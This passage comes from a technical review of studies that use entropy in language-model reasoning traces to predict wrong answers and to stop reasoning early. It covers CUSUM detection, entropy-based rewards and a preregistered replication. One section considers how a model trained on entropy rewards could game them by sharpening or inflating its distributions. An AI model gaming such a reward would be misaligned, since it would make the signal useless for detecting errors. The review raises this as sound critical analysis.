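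The study tested five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. For each model and benchmark, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They fitted it to four fifths of the traces and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test set. The table gives the average AUROC for all 30 features, for the five that describe token entropy, and for Self-Certainty, an existing score that measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform and averages this over the trace.

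| Model | GSM8K: 30 features | GSM8K: token entropy | GSM8K: Self-Certainty | ProntoQA: 30 features | ProntoQA: token entropy | ProntoQA: Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.532 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.615 |
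| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.611 |

The paper's headline figure, 0.807, is for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K. On ProntoQA, the same model's profile scored 0.519, which is close to guessing and below Self-Certainty. One possible reason is that ProntoQA's questions have true-or-false answers, so a very small model may get many of them right by luck, which no measure of the trace can predict. For Qwen 3 on GSM8K, the 30 features did no better than the single average.

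The full set of 30 features is not always necessary. The five token-entropy features alone reached 0.788 for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K. For Llama 3.1 on ProntoQA they reached 0.811, higher than both the full profile and the headline figure, though the difference is well within the variation between test sets.

### Level, slope and the first 300 tokens

Most kinds of uncertainty were higher throughout the incorrect traces, so much of the profile's success may come from its level rather than its shape. As the researchers gave the classifier more of each trace, its weights shifted from the three means towards slope and *r*². However, the slope is closely related to the difference between the late and early means, and a regression can divide weight among related features in many ways that predict equally well. Comparing a classifier that used only the means with one that used all the features would show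 more directly what the shape adds.

The paper is inconsistent about which traces have the steeper slope. According to the abstract and the feature-by-feature analysis, uncertainty usually falls more steeply in correct traces, but the discussion associates a steeper slope with incorrect ones. The pattern for *r*² varied by model, with correct traces closer to a straight line in Llama 3.1 and incorrect traces closer in the reasoning models.

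Most of the other measures were higher in incorrect traces, but the epistemic measure for the final answer was lower. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the training data support these wrong answers unusually well. But the measure is also low when the model assigns the eventual answer very little probability, so a wrong answer that stayed unlikely for most of the trace would produce the same result.

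With only the first 300 tokens of each trace, the AUROC on GSM8K reached 0.801. This counts as early detection only if the traces were much longer than 300 tokens, and the paper doesn't report their length. *ERR+* reports that the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,076 tokens on GSM8K before further training, so 300 tokens would be about a seventh of its average trace. But the 0.801 probably comes from Qwen 2.5, a non-reasoning model and the only one that scored above 0.8 on complete GSM8K traces. Non-reasoning models often finish a grade-school problem within 300 tokens, so the first 300 tokens may have been the whole solution in many of these traces.

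Grünefeld and colleagues also examined two traces in which Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely one event was than another when rolling a die. The probabilities were 50 and 25 per cent. The correct trace gave the difference, 25 per cent, and the incorrect one gave the ratio, 200 per cent. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times its local average where the incorrect trace settled on the ratio. However, it also peaked before this error, and the largest peaks in both traces were at the opening and at the heading of the final answer. Someone who didn't already know where the error was would have had trouble finding it from the peaks.

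### The instability score and the order of events

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for sudden changes in the model's predictions. Their instability signal at token *t* is

*I*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) + *H*(*t*)

where *H* is the token entropy and *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions at *t* − 1 and *t*. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they have no tokens in common. The score for a trace is the largest value of *I*.

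On the first 300 test problems of GSM8K, with responses capped at 128 tokens, the score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.681 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.657 for Llama-3.2-1B under greedy decoding. On the full benchmark, the AUROC ranged from 0.643 to 0.714 across six models. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, it ranged from 0.568 to 0.675. On 300 questions from ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, it was 0.054, meaning that correct traces nearly always had higher scores than incorrect ones. But the model answered only 2.7 per cent of these questions correctly, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the reversal may reflect the format of its answers more than its reasoning.

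The divergence adds almost nothing to the score. In the Llama run, the AUROC was 0.650 for maximum entropy alone, 0.511 for maximum divergence alone and 0.657 for the combined signal. Chen and colleagues suggest that the divergence reaches its ceiling too easily because they recorded only the 50 most likely tokens at each point. A simpler reason is that neighbouring positions in a text need different tokens. In "36 − 8 = 28", the model puts most of its probability on numbers after the minus sign and on an equals sign after the 8, so the two distributions barely overlap even though the calculation is correct.

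The score can't show that the order of events matters either, because a maximum is the same in any order. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. When they shuffled the values of *I* within each trace, the AUROC stayed at 0.657. When they shuffled the underlying distributions and recomputed *I*, which changes the divergences, the AUROC fell only to 0.652.

Shuffling does affect the maximum over the first 50 tokens, because it moves values in and out of that window. Shuffling the distributions lowered the AUROC for this maximum from 0.664 to 0.641, and shuffling the values of *I* lowered it to 0.617. Spikes near the start may therefore be somewhat more informative than spikes from anywhere in the trace. However, the evidence is weak, because only about 37 of the 300 answers were correct and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the unshuffled AUROC runs from 0.545 to 0.769.

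The position of the peak is a better test of order. In 100 traces from Llama-3.2-1B, 46 per cent of answers were correct when the peak came in the first quarter, 35 per cent in the second quarter, and 14 per cent in the second half. Chen and colleagues call early instability "corrective" and late instability "destructive", on the theory that an early disruption leaves time to recover. These labels describe only the position of the peak, not an observed correction. The late group had just 14 traces, two of them correct, so two more correct answers would have doubled its accuracy.

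To check whether late peaks left too little text for a recovery, the study also located the highest value within the first 50 tokens. Accuracy was 54 per cent when this peak fell in the first quarter of the window, 47 per cent in the second quarter and 28 per cent in the second half. This is the study's best evidence that timing matters, but it comes from one small model and the same 100 traces.

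### Uneven information

The series can also be described by how uniform it is. The uniform information density hypothesis, from research on human language, holds that effective communication spreads information fairly evenly. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* applies this idea to individual steps and to whole traces. On three difficult mathematics benchmarks, success was associated with low uniformity across the whole trace, the opposite of what the hypothesis would predict for good communication.

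Uneven uncertainty across a trace is compatible with a steady fall, but also with a steady rise or a few isolated spikes, so unevenness alone doesn't show whether uncertainty rises or falls over the trace.

*InfoDensity* examines the direction of entropy change in solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the first incorrect step. The researchers ran five models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, on these solutions and recorded the average token entropy of each step. Averaged over many solutions, entropy generally fell faster and ended lower in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, although the fall was weaker for two Qwen3 models on two of the four benchmarks. The drop at a single step was almost useless for telling correct steps from first errors, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.53. Other models had written the solutions, so the entropies measure how predictable the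 text was to a model reading it and may differ from those of a model writing its own trace.

### Rewarding a fall in entropy

Both *InfoDensity* and *ERR+* reward falling entropy during training because it is associated with correct answers, but they define a fall differently. For each step, *InfoDensity* takes the highest entropy from that step to the end of the trace. It averages these maxima, divides the average by log 20, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a quality score. A late spike lowers the score because it raises the maximum for every earlier step as well as its own.

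*ERR+* adds up every drop in entropy of at least 0.01 nats from one token to the next and divides the total by the logarithm of the trace's length. It does not penalize rises. Both methods give this reward only to traces with correct answers. Both also reward brevity, but *ERR+* does so in a separate second phase of training.

The two definitions can favour opposite patterns. The ten token entropies in the pencil example earn an *InfoDensity* quality score of 0.84. Sorting them from highest to lowest would raise the score to 0.91. For *ERR+*, however, the original series has drops totalling 1.02 nats, while the sorted series has only 0.58, because entropy that rises and falls repeatedly produces more total decline than a single smooth descent. (The actual methods use 50-token chunks and single tokens in place of these steps.)

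Both methods improved accuracy. *InfoDensity* raised the average accuracy of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on four benchmarks from 36.5 to 50.8 per cent and shortened its responses by about a third. The model solved 27.6 per cent of the problems it had previously failed. On almost all of those newly solved problems, it had earlier run out of its 16,384 tokens before answering, so much of the gain came from finishing in time. *ERR+* raised the same model's accuracy on a different set of five benchmarks from 63.0 to 66.1 per cent on average across four training runs, and to 68.4 per cent in the best run.

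These gains don't show that falling entropy is still a sign of good reasoning after a model has been trained on it. A model could reduce its entropy by sharpening every distribution, as a lower temperature would. Halving every entropy in the pencil example would leave the reasoning unchanged but raise the *InfoDensity* score to 0.92, slightly higher than sorting the entropies would. Rewarding only correct traces limits this incentive, but the model may still sharpen its distributions in incorrect traces, because it can't determine while writing whether its answer will be correct.

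*ERR+* looks for one form of this problem, in which the model inflates its entropy so that it can reduce it again. It reports, as reassurance, that total rises and total drops in entropy stayed about equal. But the two totals differ only by the gap between the first and last entropies, which is at most about 12 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. After the first phase of training, the drops alone averaged about 281 nats per trace, so the ratio of rises to drops would be close to 1 whether or not the model inflated its entropy.

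Entropy changed direction 1,013 times per trace with ordinary reinforcement learning and 610 times with *ERR+*. The traces also became shorter, from 2,281 to 1,324 tokens on the same benchmark, so the rate per token barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.46.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers seems to leave the entropy pattern largely intact. When Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, about 87 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same in the original and trained models. There is no similar evidence for rewards based on entropy itself. A direct test would measure how well the entropy series separates correct from incorrect traces before and after training, using the same problems. If this separation, measured by AUROC, fell while accuracy rose, the reward would have improved the model but made its entropy less useful for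 detecting errors.

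## Uncertainty about the final answer

Token entropy reflects uncertainty about both the wording and the answer. Forced answers avoid much of this problem because the model has to write only the answer. Researchers can force answers at many points along a trace to see whether a model settles on its answer gradually or all at once.

### Forced answers at successive points

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, force the model to answer every 128 tokens. They append a phrase such as "The answer is" to the partial trace, let the model write an answer, and average the entropy over that answer's tokens. The model then continues the trace without the forced answer, so the measurement doesn't affect the later reasoning.

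This average only approximates answer entropy, and it depends on how long the answer is. Suppose a model gives equal probability to 7 and 9. The answer is one token, and its entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Now suppose the model gives equal probability to 204 and 317, and each digit is a token. The model is just as uncertain, and the first digit again has an entropy of 0.69 nats. But the first digit determines the other two, so their entropy is zero and the average is only 0.23 nats.

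A forced answer can also be right at one point and wrong at the next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes between an available answer, which the model gives when forced, and a stable one, which it also gives at every later point. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence written by three Qwen3 models. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, they found about three brief flips per trace, in which the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences.

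### The two-phase pattern

Xu and colleagues ran their main analysis on 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic, using three open-weight reasoning models. In the averaged curves, entropy starts on a high plateau, which they call the Uncertainty Region, then falls abruptly to a low plateau, the Confidence Region, where it stays until the end. Fewer than 20 per cent of forced answers were correct in the first region, compared with more than 60 per cent in the second.

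The table gives the position of the change as a share of the trace's length and the correlation between that position and whether the final answer is correct.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | Qwen3 Thinking (4B) | Qwen3 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change on easy problems | 33.9% | 31.0% | 30.0% |
| Change on hard problems | 56.4% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Correlation with accuracy | −0.45 | −0.36 | −0.26 |

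Traces that settled earlier were more often correct, but the correlations are modest. Timing accounts for between 7 and 20 per cent of the variation in correctness (the squared correlations). Here too, problem difficulty could explain much of the link. Computing the correlations separately for easy and hard problems would help show whether timing predicts correctness beyond what difficulty already predicts.

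Xu and colleagues also suggest that timing matters most for the distilled model because its internal representations are less robust, but the data can't support a ranking of the models. With 100 problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the strongest correlation (about −0.59 to −0.28) overlaps considerably with the interval for the weakest (about −0.43 to −0.07).

Models often kept writing long after they had reached the right answer, in many cases for more than 30 per cent of the trace. Similarly, Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its forced answer last changed. But we can identify the last change only once the trace is complete. Until then, a model that has settled on an answer looks the same as one that is about to change it again. To save computation, a program has to tell them apart while the model is still writing.

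### Detecting the change as it happens

Xu and colleagues use CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a change in a series as new observations arrive. It requires two probability distributions, *f*₀ for the entropies of uncertain steps and *f*₁ for those of confident steps. Each new entropy *H* gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that value is under *f*₁ than under *f*₀:

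*Z* = log(*f*₁(*H*) / *f*₀(*H*))

For example, suppose uncertain steps have a mean entropy of 1.0 nat, confident steps have a mean of 0.2, and both distributions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3. The density of a Gaussian is proportional to exp(−(*H* − mean)²/2σ²), and the constants cancel because the standard deviations are equal. This leaves

*Z* = [(*H* − 1.0)² − (*H* − 0.2)²] / (2 × 0.09) = 5.33 − 8.89*H*

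An entropy below 0.6, halfway between the two means, gives a positive score and counts as evidence of confidence. The detector adds up the scores but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *Z*)

It fires when the total reaches a threshold *h*. With a threshold of 5, it fires at the fifth step of this series:

| Step | Entropy | Score | Running total |
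|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −4.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −2.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 3.56 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.56 | 7.11 |

Because the total resets, later evidence doesn't have to offset a long uncertain stretch. The running total also guards against stopping at a brief dip in entropy. In the series 1.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0, the second step raises the total to 2.67 and the third brings it back to zero, whereas a rule that stopped at the first entropy below 0.4 would have ended the trace at step 2.

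If the steps are independent, the average wait for a false alarm is at least *e*^*h* steps, or 148 for a threshold of 5. The average delay in detecting a real change is roughly *h* divided by the average score of a confident step. That average score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *f*₁ from *f*₀, which is 3.56 nats in this example.

Real traces are much harder to classify. Xu and colleagues estimated the two distributions from histograms and found divergences of only 0.87 to 1.31 nats. They also chose thresholds of 35, 65 and 125 for the three models. If the theory applied exactly, a threshold of 35 would allow about one false alarm in 10¹⁵ steps. They explain that waiting is safer because accuracy keeps improving for about 20 steps after entropy falls.

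They estimate that these thresholds mean a delay of 40 to 95 steps, or roughly 5,000 to 12,000 tokens. For both Qwen3 models, the expected delay is longer than the average trace on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This helps explain why the method shortened those traces by only about 5 per cent.

### Stopping early

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on GPQA-Diamond and on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They compared it with complete traces and with two existing rules for stopping early. DEER stops once the model's confidence in a forced answer passes a threshold, and Dynasor stops when successive forced answers agree. The table shows averages over the three models and three benchmarks.

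| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 64.3% | 13,814 | – |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 | 10.1% |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 | 9.1% |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 12,608 | 8.7% |

CUSUM was more accurate than the other two rules at about the same length. It shortened the traces by slightly less than the 11.1 per cent given in the paper's abstract, and accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, where the 4-billion-parameter model had to predict the output of programs, accuracy fell further, from 90.9 to 86.6 per cent, the same as with DEER. Cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length would be a useful further baseline, because it would show how much of the result depends on detecting the change.

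The detector responds to certainty, whether or not the answer is correct. On AIME 2025, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 7,516 tokens on traces that settled on a correct answer and 19,210 on those that settled on a wrong one. CUSUM shortened the correct traces by 13 per cent and the wrong ones by 20 per cent. Stopping early changed about 4 per cent of the correct answers to wrong ones and corrected none of the wrong ones.

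*Think or Not?* (2025) reports much larger savings with a simpler rule, which computes the entropy over a set of candidate answers and stops the reasoning once the average falls below a threshold. On AIME 2025, the reasoning model QwQ-32B used 68 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 70.7 to 71.3 per cent, a difference of one correct answer in 150 runs. But with a looser threshold, accuracy on ProntoQA fell from nearly 100 to 71.6 per cent.

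It is unclear why a single threshold worked so well there when DEER, which also acts on a single step, lost more than four points in the other study. The two studies used different models, definitions of uncertainty and ways of dividing the trace. Running both rules on the same traces would show which of these differences matters.

### Weighting votes

The detector can also help choose an answer from many traces generated for the same problem. Ordinary voting, known as self-consistency, counts each trace's answer equally. Xu and colleagues instead weight each vote by the trace's final CUSUM total, so that traces with a long confident stretch count for more.

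On AIME 2025, weighted voting did better than ordinary voting for all three models. With 64 traces per problem, it scored 3.33 points higher for Qwen3-4B, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem benchmark. The researchers estimated the variability of smaller votes by drawing subsets from the same 64 traces. This method can't measure the error for the largest vote, because there is only one way to choose all 64.

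The weight also depends on how long the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. In the worked example, ten more steps at an entropy of 0.2 would raise the total from 7 to about 43, so the trace would get six times the weight for text that adds nothing to the answer. Weighting by the entropy of the last forced answer would avoid this and be a natural comparison.

### Does the entropy really fall abruptly?

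The averaged curves are weaker evidence of an abrupt change than they appear. Xu and colleagues aligned the traces at each one's steepest drop in entropy before averaging them. Every trace has a steepest drop, even if nothing special happened there. In the pencil example, the steepest drop is at step 4, where the model makes its mistake.

To see what aligning can do, suppose that entropy changes by a random amount at each of 100 moves, with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats and a slight downward drift of 0.005 nats per move. This is a random walk, and it has no change point because every move follows the same rule. On average, the steepest of the 100 falls is about 0.5 nats. The average decline over the whole trace is also about 0.5 nats, so the other 99 moves must average out to zero. If we align many such traces at their steepest falls and average them, we get a flat line, a sudden drop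 of half a nat and another flat line. (Real entropies can't fall below zero, which this calculation ignores.)

Noise that is independent from step to step would instead make the aligned average show a spike followed by a dip, with the same level on either side, because the steepest fall would usually run from an unusually high value to an unusually low one. If the noise surrounded a steady decline, the spike and dip would appear on a slope. The two plateaus therefore rule out independent noise as the whole explanation. They don't rule out fluctuations that persist across steps, which are likely because successive forced answers depend on nearly the same text.

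This problem also arises in other fields. In *Red noise and regime shifts*, Rudnick and Davis (2003) examined apparent shifts in the climate of the North Pacific. They generated random series with the same mix of slow and fast variation as the real record but no regimes, and showed that these could account for the apparent shifts.

Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, studied how people learn to sort images by a rule. They aligned the learners at the point where each began a long run of mostly correct responses, and accuracy appeared to jump by 41 percentage points. Because aligning can exaggerate a jump, they simulated learners with 676 combinations of true ability before and after the change. A jump as large as the observed one occurred only when the underlying change was about as large, so they concluded that the jump was real. Researchers could run the same check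 on reasoning traces by simulating gradual declines and random walks with realistic persistence, aligning them in the same way, and seeing whether the drop in the real data is larger.

Xu and colleagues offer other evidence, including plots of six individual traces. These show a high plateau, a steep fall and a low plateau without any averaging, so abrupt changes do occur in some traces, but six examples are too few to show how common they are.

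Accuracy also rises at the aligned point, and since accuracy wasn't used to choose that point, the rise suggests that the fall in entropy reflects a lasting change in the model's answer. It doesn't show that this fall differs from the smaller ones around it. The largest fall in a random walk is lasting too, and accuracy would rise with it if lower entropy generally goes with better answers.

The divergences between the two regions are weak evidence of an abrupt change. If entropy declined in a straight line from 1 to 0, splitting the trace in the middle would still separate the values perfectly, with every value in the first half higher than every value in the second. The measured divergences are also fairly small. For two Gaussians with equal standard deviations, they correspond to means 1.3 to 2.4 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.7 in the worked example.

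Xu and colleagues argue that CUSUM can still detect a shift when successive entropies are related, provided that the variance of their sum over *n* steps grows more slowly than *n*². They infer from the size of the drop that this condition holds. If the entropies followed a random walk, the variance of the sum would grow as *n*³, so the argument assumes that they don't. Measuring how the variance grows would test this directly.

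One of their results seems to count against a clean change. In 63 per cent of the distilled model's traces on AIME 2025, a step that looked confident was followed at some point by one that looked uncertain. Only 36 per cent switched once and stayed confident, and 1 per cent never looked confident. (The accuracies reported for these groups imply about 62 per cent overall, while the same model scored 41 per cent in the main results, so the groups may come from different runs.)

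But this criterion is too strict to tell abrupt changes from gradual ones. In the worked example, a confident step has a 9 per cent chance of an entropy above 0.6, which would make it look uncertain. Over 20 independent confident steps, the chance that at least one looks uncertain is 85 per cent. Most traces with a perfectly abrupt change would therefore fall into the 63 per cent group.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on aligning

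A better test is to compare the largest change in each trace with the second largest. In a random walk of 100 Gaussian moves, the largest is typically about 1.2 times the second largest. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* for 3,119 traces of gpt-oss-20b solving competition mathematics problems. They forced an answer after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in it. In the median trace, the largest rise in confidence was 4.6 times the second largest. Most confidence values were also close to either the starting level or the final level.

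This is the strongest evidence for abrupt changes, although the choice of traces favoured finding them. The researchers dropped traces in which the model was already right without reasoning, and those in which its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. Every remaining trace therefore had a large total rise, which makes a large single rise more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The pattern was also noisier in the two other models they tested.

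Scalena and colleagues found that the timing of the change depended mainly on the model. It came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace in a Gemma 4 model, depending on the benchmark, and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. Xu and colleagues found that difficulty mattered more than the model, but two of their three models came from the same family and the third was built on a related one, so they were less likely to see differences between families.

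*Think or Not?* reports more varied patterns. It rescales QwQ-32B's traces to a common length and averages them without aligning them. Entropy fell quickly near the start on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and smoothly throughout on MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). On ProntoQA, it rose before it fell.

The smooth curves are consistent with an abrupt change in each trace, because plain averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual, which is the opposite of the problem with aligning. Suppose three traces each drop from 1.0 to 0.2 nats in a single step, one at step 3, one at step 5 and one at step 7. Their average declines gradually, from 1.0 to 0.73, 0.47 and finally 0.2. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that the accuracy of forced answers, averaged over problems, rose gradually as the reasoning got longer, but accuracy on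 each problem could still have risen abruptly.

The ProntoQA curve is harder to reconcile with the two-phase pattern. Average uncertainty could never rise if every trace moved once from a high plateau to a lower one, so some of these traces must have become less certain before they became more certain. *Think or Not?* suggests that this happens because the questions have only two possible answers. A model may begin with a confident guess and then lose confidence as it starts to work through the problem.

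Other traces have no uncertain phase. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave its answer to one mathematics problem a probability of 0.97 after the first step, and the next ten steps barely changed it. In the same study, a Qwen2.5 model's probability for its answer to another problem jumped from 0.00 to 1.00 in a single step. Datta and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on a mixture of tasks, including multiple-choice questions and choosing a software tool, and found that its forced answer changed in only 32 per cent of cases. In the rest, the answer it gave before reasoning stayed the same, although its confidence in that answer may have grown.

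## A preregistered replication and the problem of trace length

Most of the results so far rest on one study each, and the researchers could choose their analysis after seeing the data. An independent study has since tested one claim about answer entropy, with the hypotheses and criteria fixed in advance.

### Shape and size

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, by Xinghao Zhao, proposes a simple check on a trace. After each step, the model writes five continuations of up to 150 tokens, and the answers they reach give an estimate of the answer entropy. Zhao calls a trace monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next:

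H(*k* + 1) ≤ H(*k*) + 0.01 for every *k*

A flat series counts as monotone, so a trace passes if all five answers agree at every step. The pencil trace reaches the right answer but fails with two violations, because its answer entropy rises at step 2 (from 0.90 to 0.95) and at step 5 (from 0.33 to 0.67).

Zhao ran a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems. Of the 221 monotone traces, 68.8 per cent were correct, compared with 46.8 per cent of the other 79. The drop in entropy from the first step to the last had a rank correlation with correctness of only −0.06. Zhao concluded that the shape of the series predicts correctness but the size of the drop does not.

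Both can be true because the drop can be small on easy problems and on hard ones. On an easy problem, the five answers may agree from the start, so the drop is zero and the answer is usually right. On a hard one, the model may be as uncertain at the end as at the beginning, so the drop is also near zero.

The gap between monotone and other traces persisted in larger runs with the same model. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, accuracy was 93.2 per cent for monotone traces and 81.7 per cent for the rest. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the figures were 63.7 and 30.4 per cent.

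But Zhao reported the correlation for the total drop only in the pilot, and the pilot was unusual. The model solved 63.0 per cent of the pilot problems but about 89.5 per cent of the full benchmark. A random sample of 300 would rarely miss the true rate by more than 4 points, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. Three further runs of 300 problems, each with a different random seed, gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, all well below the pilot's 21.9.

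### The replication

For *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) registered five hypotheses in a public archive before the main runs. The study used both benchmarks in full and covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including one reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the gap in accuracy between monotone and other traces, the rank correlation between the total drop and correctness, and the AUROC of three scores.

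| Model and benchmark | Monotone traces | Gap (points) | Total drop: correlation | AUROC: monotone flag | AUROC: number of violations | AUROC: final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 56.3% | 9.6 | −0.02 | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH-500 | 14.6% | 27.5 | 0.41 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 69.3% | 20.7 | 0.03 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
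| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 51.1% | 21.9 | 0.13 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH-500 | 15.7% | 21.9 | 0.37 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, GSM8K | 1.3% | 48.9 | 0.46 | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

The replication supported the claim about shape. The gaps for Qwen2.5, the model Zhao used, were close to Zhao's full-scale figures, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero on both benchmarks, as the registered criterion required. The number of violations also predicted correctness in all eight combinations. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 88.8 per cent with no violations to 84.2 with one, 69.9 with two and 47.1 with three or more.

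The claim about the total drop held only for Qwen2.5 and Mistral on GSM8K, where the correlation met the registered criterion of falling between −0.10 and 0.10. Zhao had tested the first of these combinations, so the original result replicated but didn't generalise, even to the same model on harder problems.

The length of the continuations may help explain this. Qwen2.5's median trace on MATH-500 was about 470 tokens, so a 150-token continuation from the first step will often stop before it reaches an answer. The program then takes the last number in the text as the answer, and these numbers are likely to vary. Entropy would therefore start high on both easy and hard problems, and the total drop would depend mainly on the final entropy. Repeating the runs with longer continuations would test this.

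Final entropy ranked traces better than the monotone flag in all eight combinations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the flag has only two values and can't rank traces within either group. The flag also misses most of the correct traces when few traces are monotone. On MATH-500, only about 21 per cent of Qwen2.5's correct traces were monotone, which is why the AUROC was just 0.569 despite a gap of 27.5 points.

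The number of violations is a fairer comparison because it takes more values, and final entropy outperformed it in seven of the eight runs. The exception was again Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. In most of these runs, the model's uncertainty at the end predicted correctness better than whether its uncertainty had ever risen.

Stopping early also worked less well than in the pilot. Zhao found that the first two changes in entropy gave 76 per cent of the full gap. For Qwen2.5, Cochran got 50 per cent on GSM8K and 22 per cent on MATH-500. Only Mistral on GSM8K exceeded Zhao's figure, and its median trace had three points, so the first two changes were often the whole series.

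The last registered hypothesis concerned a filter that combines the number of violations with the agreement among the final five answers. For Qwen2.5, the filter lowered the share of wrong answers among accepted traces by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 15.5 points on MATH-500. This result calls for some caution because the original code accepted too many traces, and Cochran corrected the comparison after seeing the outcome.

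### Shared answers and other differences

Final entropy has an advantage in this comparison. Cochran counted a trace as correct if most of its last five answers were correct, and calculated final entropy from the same five answers. Chance variation in those answers can therefore make final entropy correlate with correctness.

Suppose that on each problem in a set, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. Its uncertainty is the same on every problem, so that uncertainty can't predict which ones it will get right. Low entropy across five sampled answers would still appear to predict correctness, because the majority answer is right 88 per cent of the time when all five happen to agree and only 60 per cent of the time when they split three to two.

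To measure this effect, Cochran reran Qwen2.5 on 100 MATH-500 problems and scored each trace by its own answer instead. Final entropy's AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the violation count's AUROC stayed at 0.660. Most of final entropy's lead disappeared, and 100 problems are too few to show whether the remaining difference is real.

The two studies also generated traces differently. Cochran sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and stopped traces at 600 tokens, while Zhao used a temperature of 0.1 and a limit of 512 tokens. These differences make the agreement on shape more convincing, because the result doesn't depend on one exact procedure, but they also make the disagreement about the total drop harder to interpret.

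The token limit could have produced a correlation by itself. It cut off 36 per cent of Qwen2.5's traces on MATH-500, and when a trace is unfinished, the model is likely to be uncertain at the end and its answer is likely to be wrong. But when Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens, only 3.2 per cent of traces were unfinished, and the correlation became stronger, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.57. Temperature had almost no effect on trace length or the number of unfinished traces, though it may still affect how certain the model is at the end.

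The division into steps is a more serious problem. Zhao split traces at markers such as "Step 1:". Cochran told the model to put each step on its own line, but the program split the text only at blank lines and allowed at most eight steps. In a sample of Qwen2.5's MATH-500 traces, the median was 7 steps; splitting at every line would have given 25. Mistral often left no blank lines, and 14 per cent of its GSM8K traces had too few steps to analyse.

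The replication provides little evidence about reasoning models. The monotone flag fired on 17 of the distilled model's 1,319 GSM8K traces and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 traces, so that model's gaps in the table are very imprecise. The model also scored 34.0 per cent on GSM8K, far below its usual level.

Cochran attributes the low score to the 600-token limit, but in a sample of 50 problems, that limit cut off only 18 per cent of the model's GSM8K traces. The 150-token limit on continuations may matter more. If the model often reached that limit before giving an answer, its high final entropies partly reflect unfinished text, and the AUROC of 0.812 partly measures whether the model finished within it.

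### What five answers can show

With five answers, entropy can take only seven values, one for each way the answers can split:

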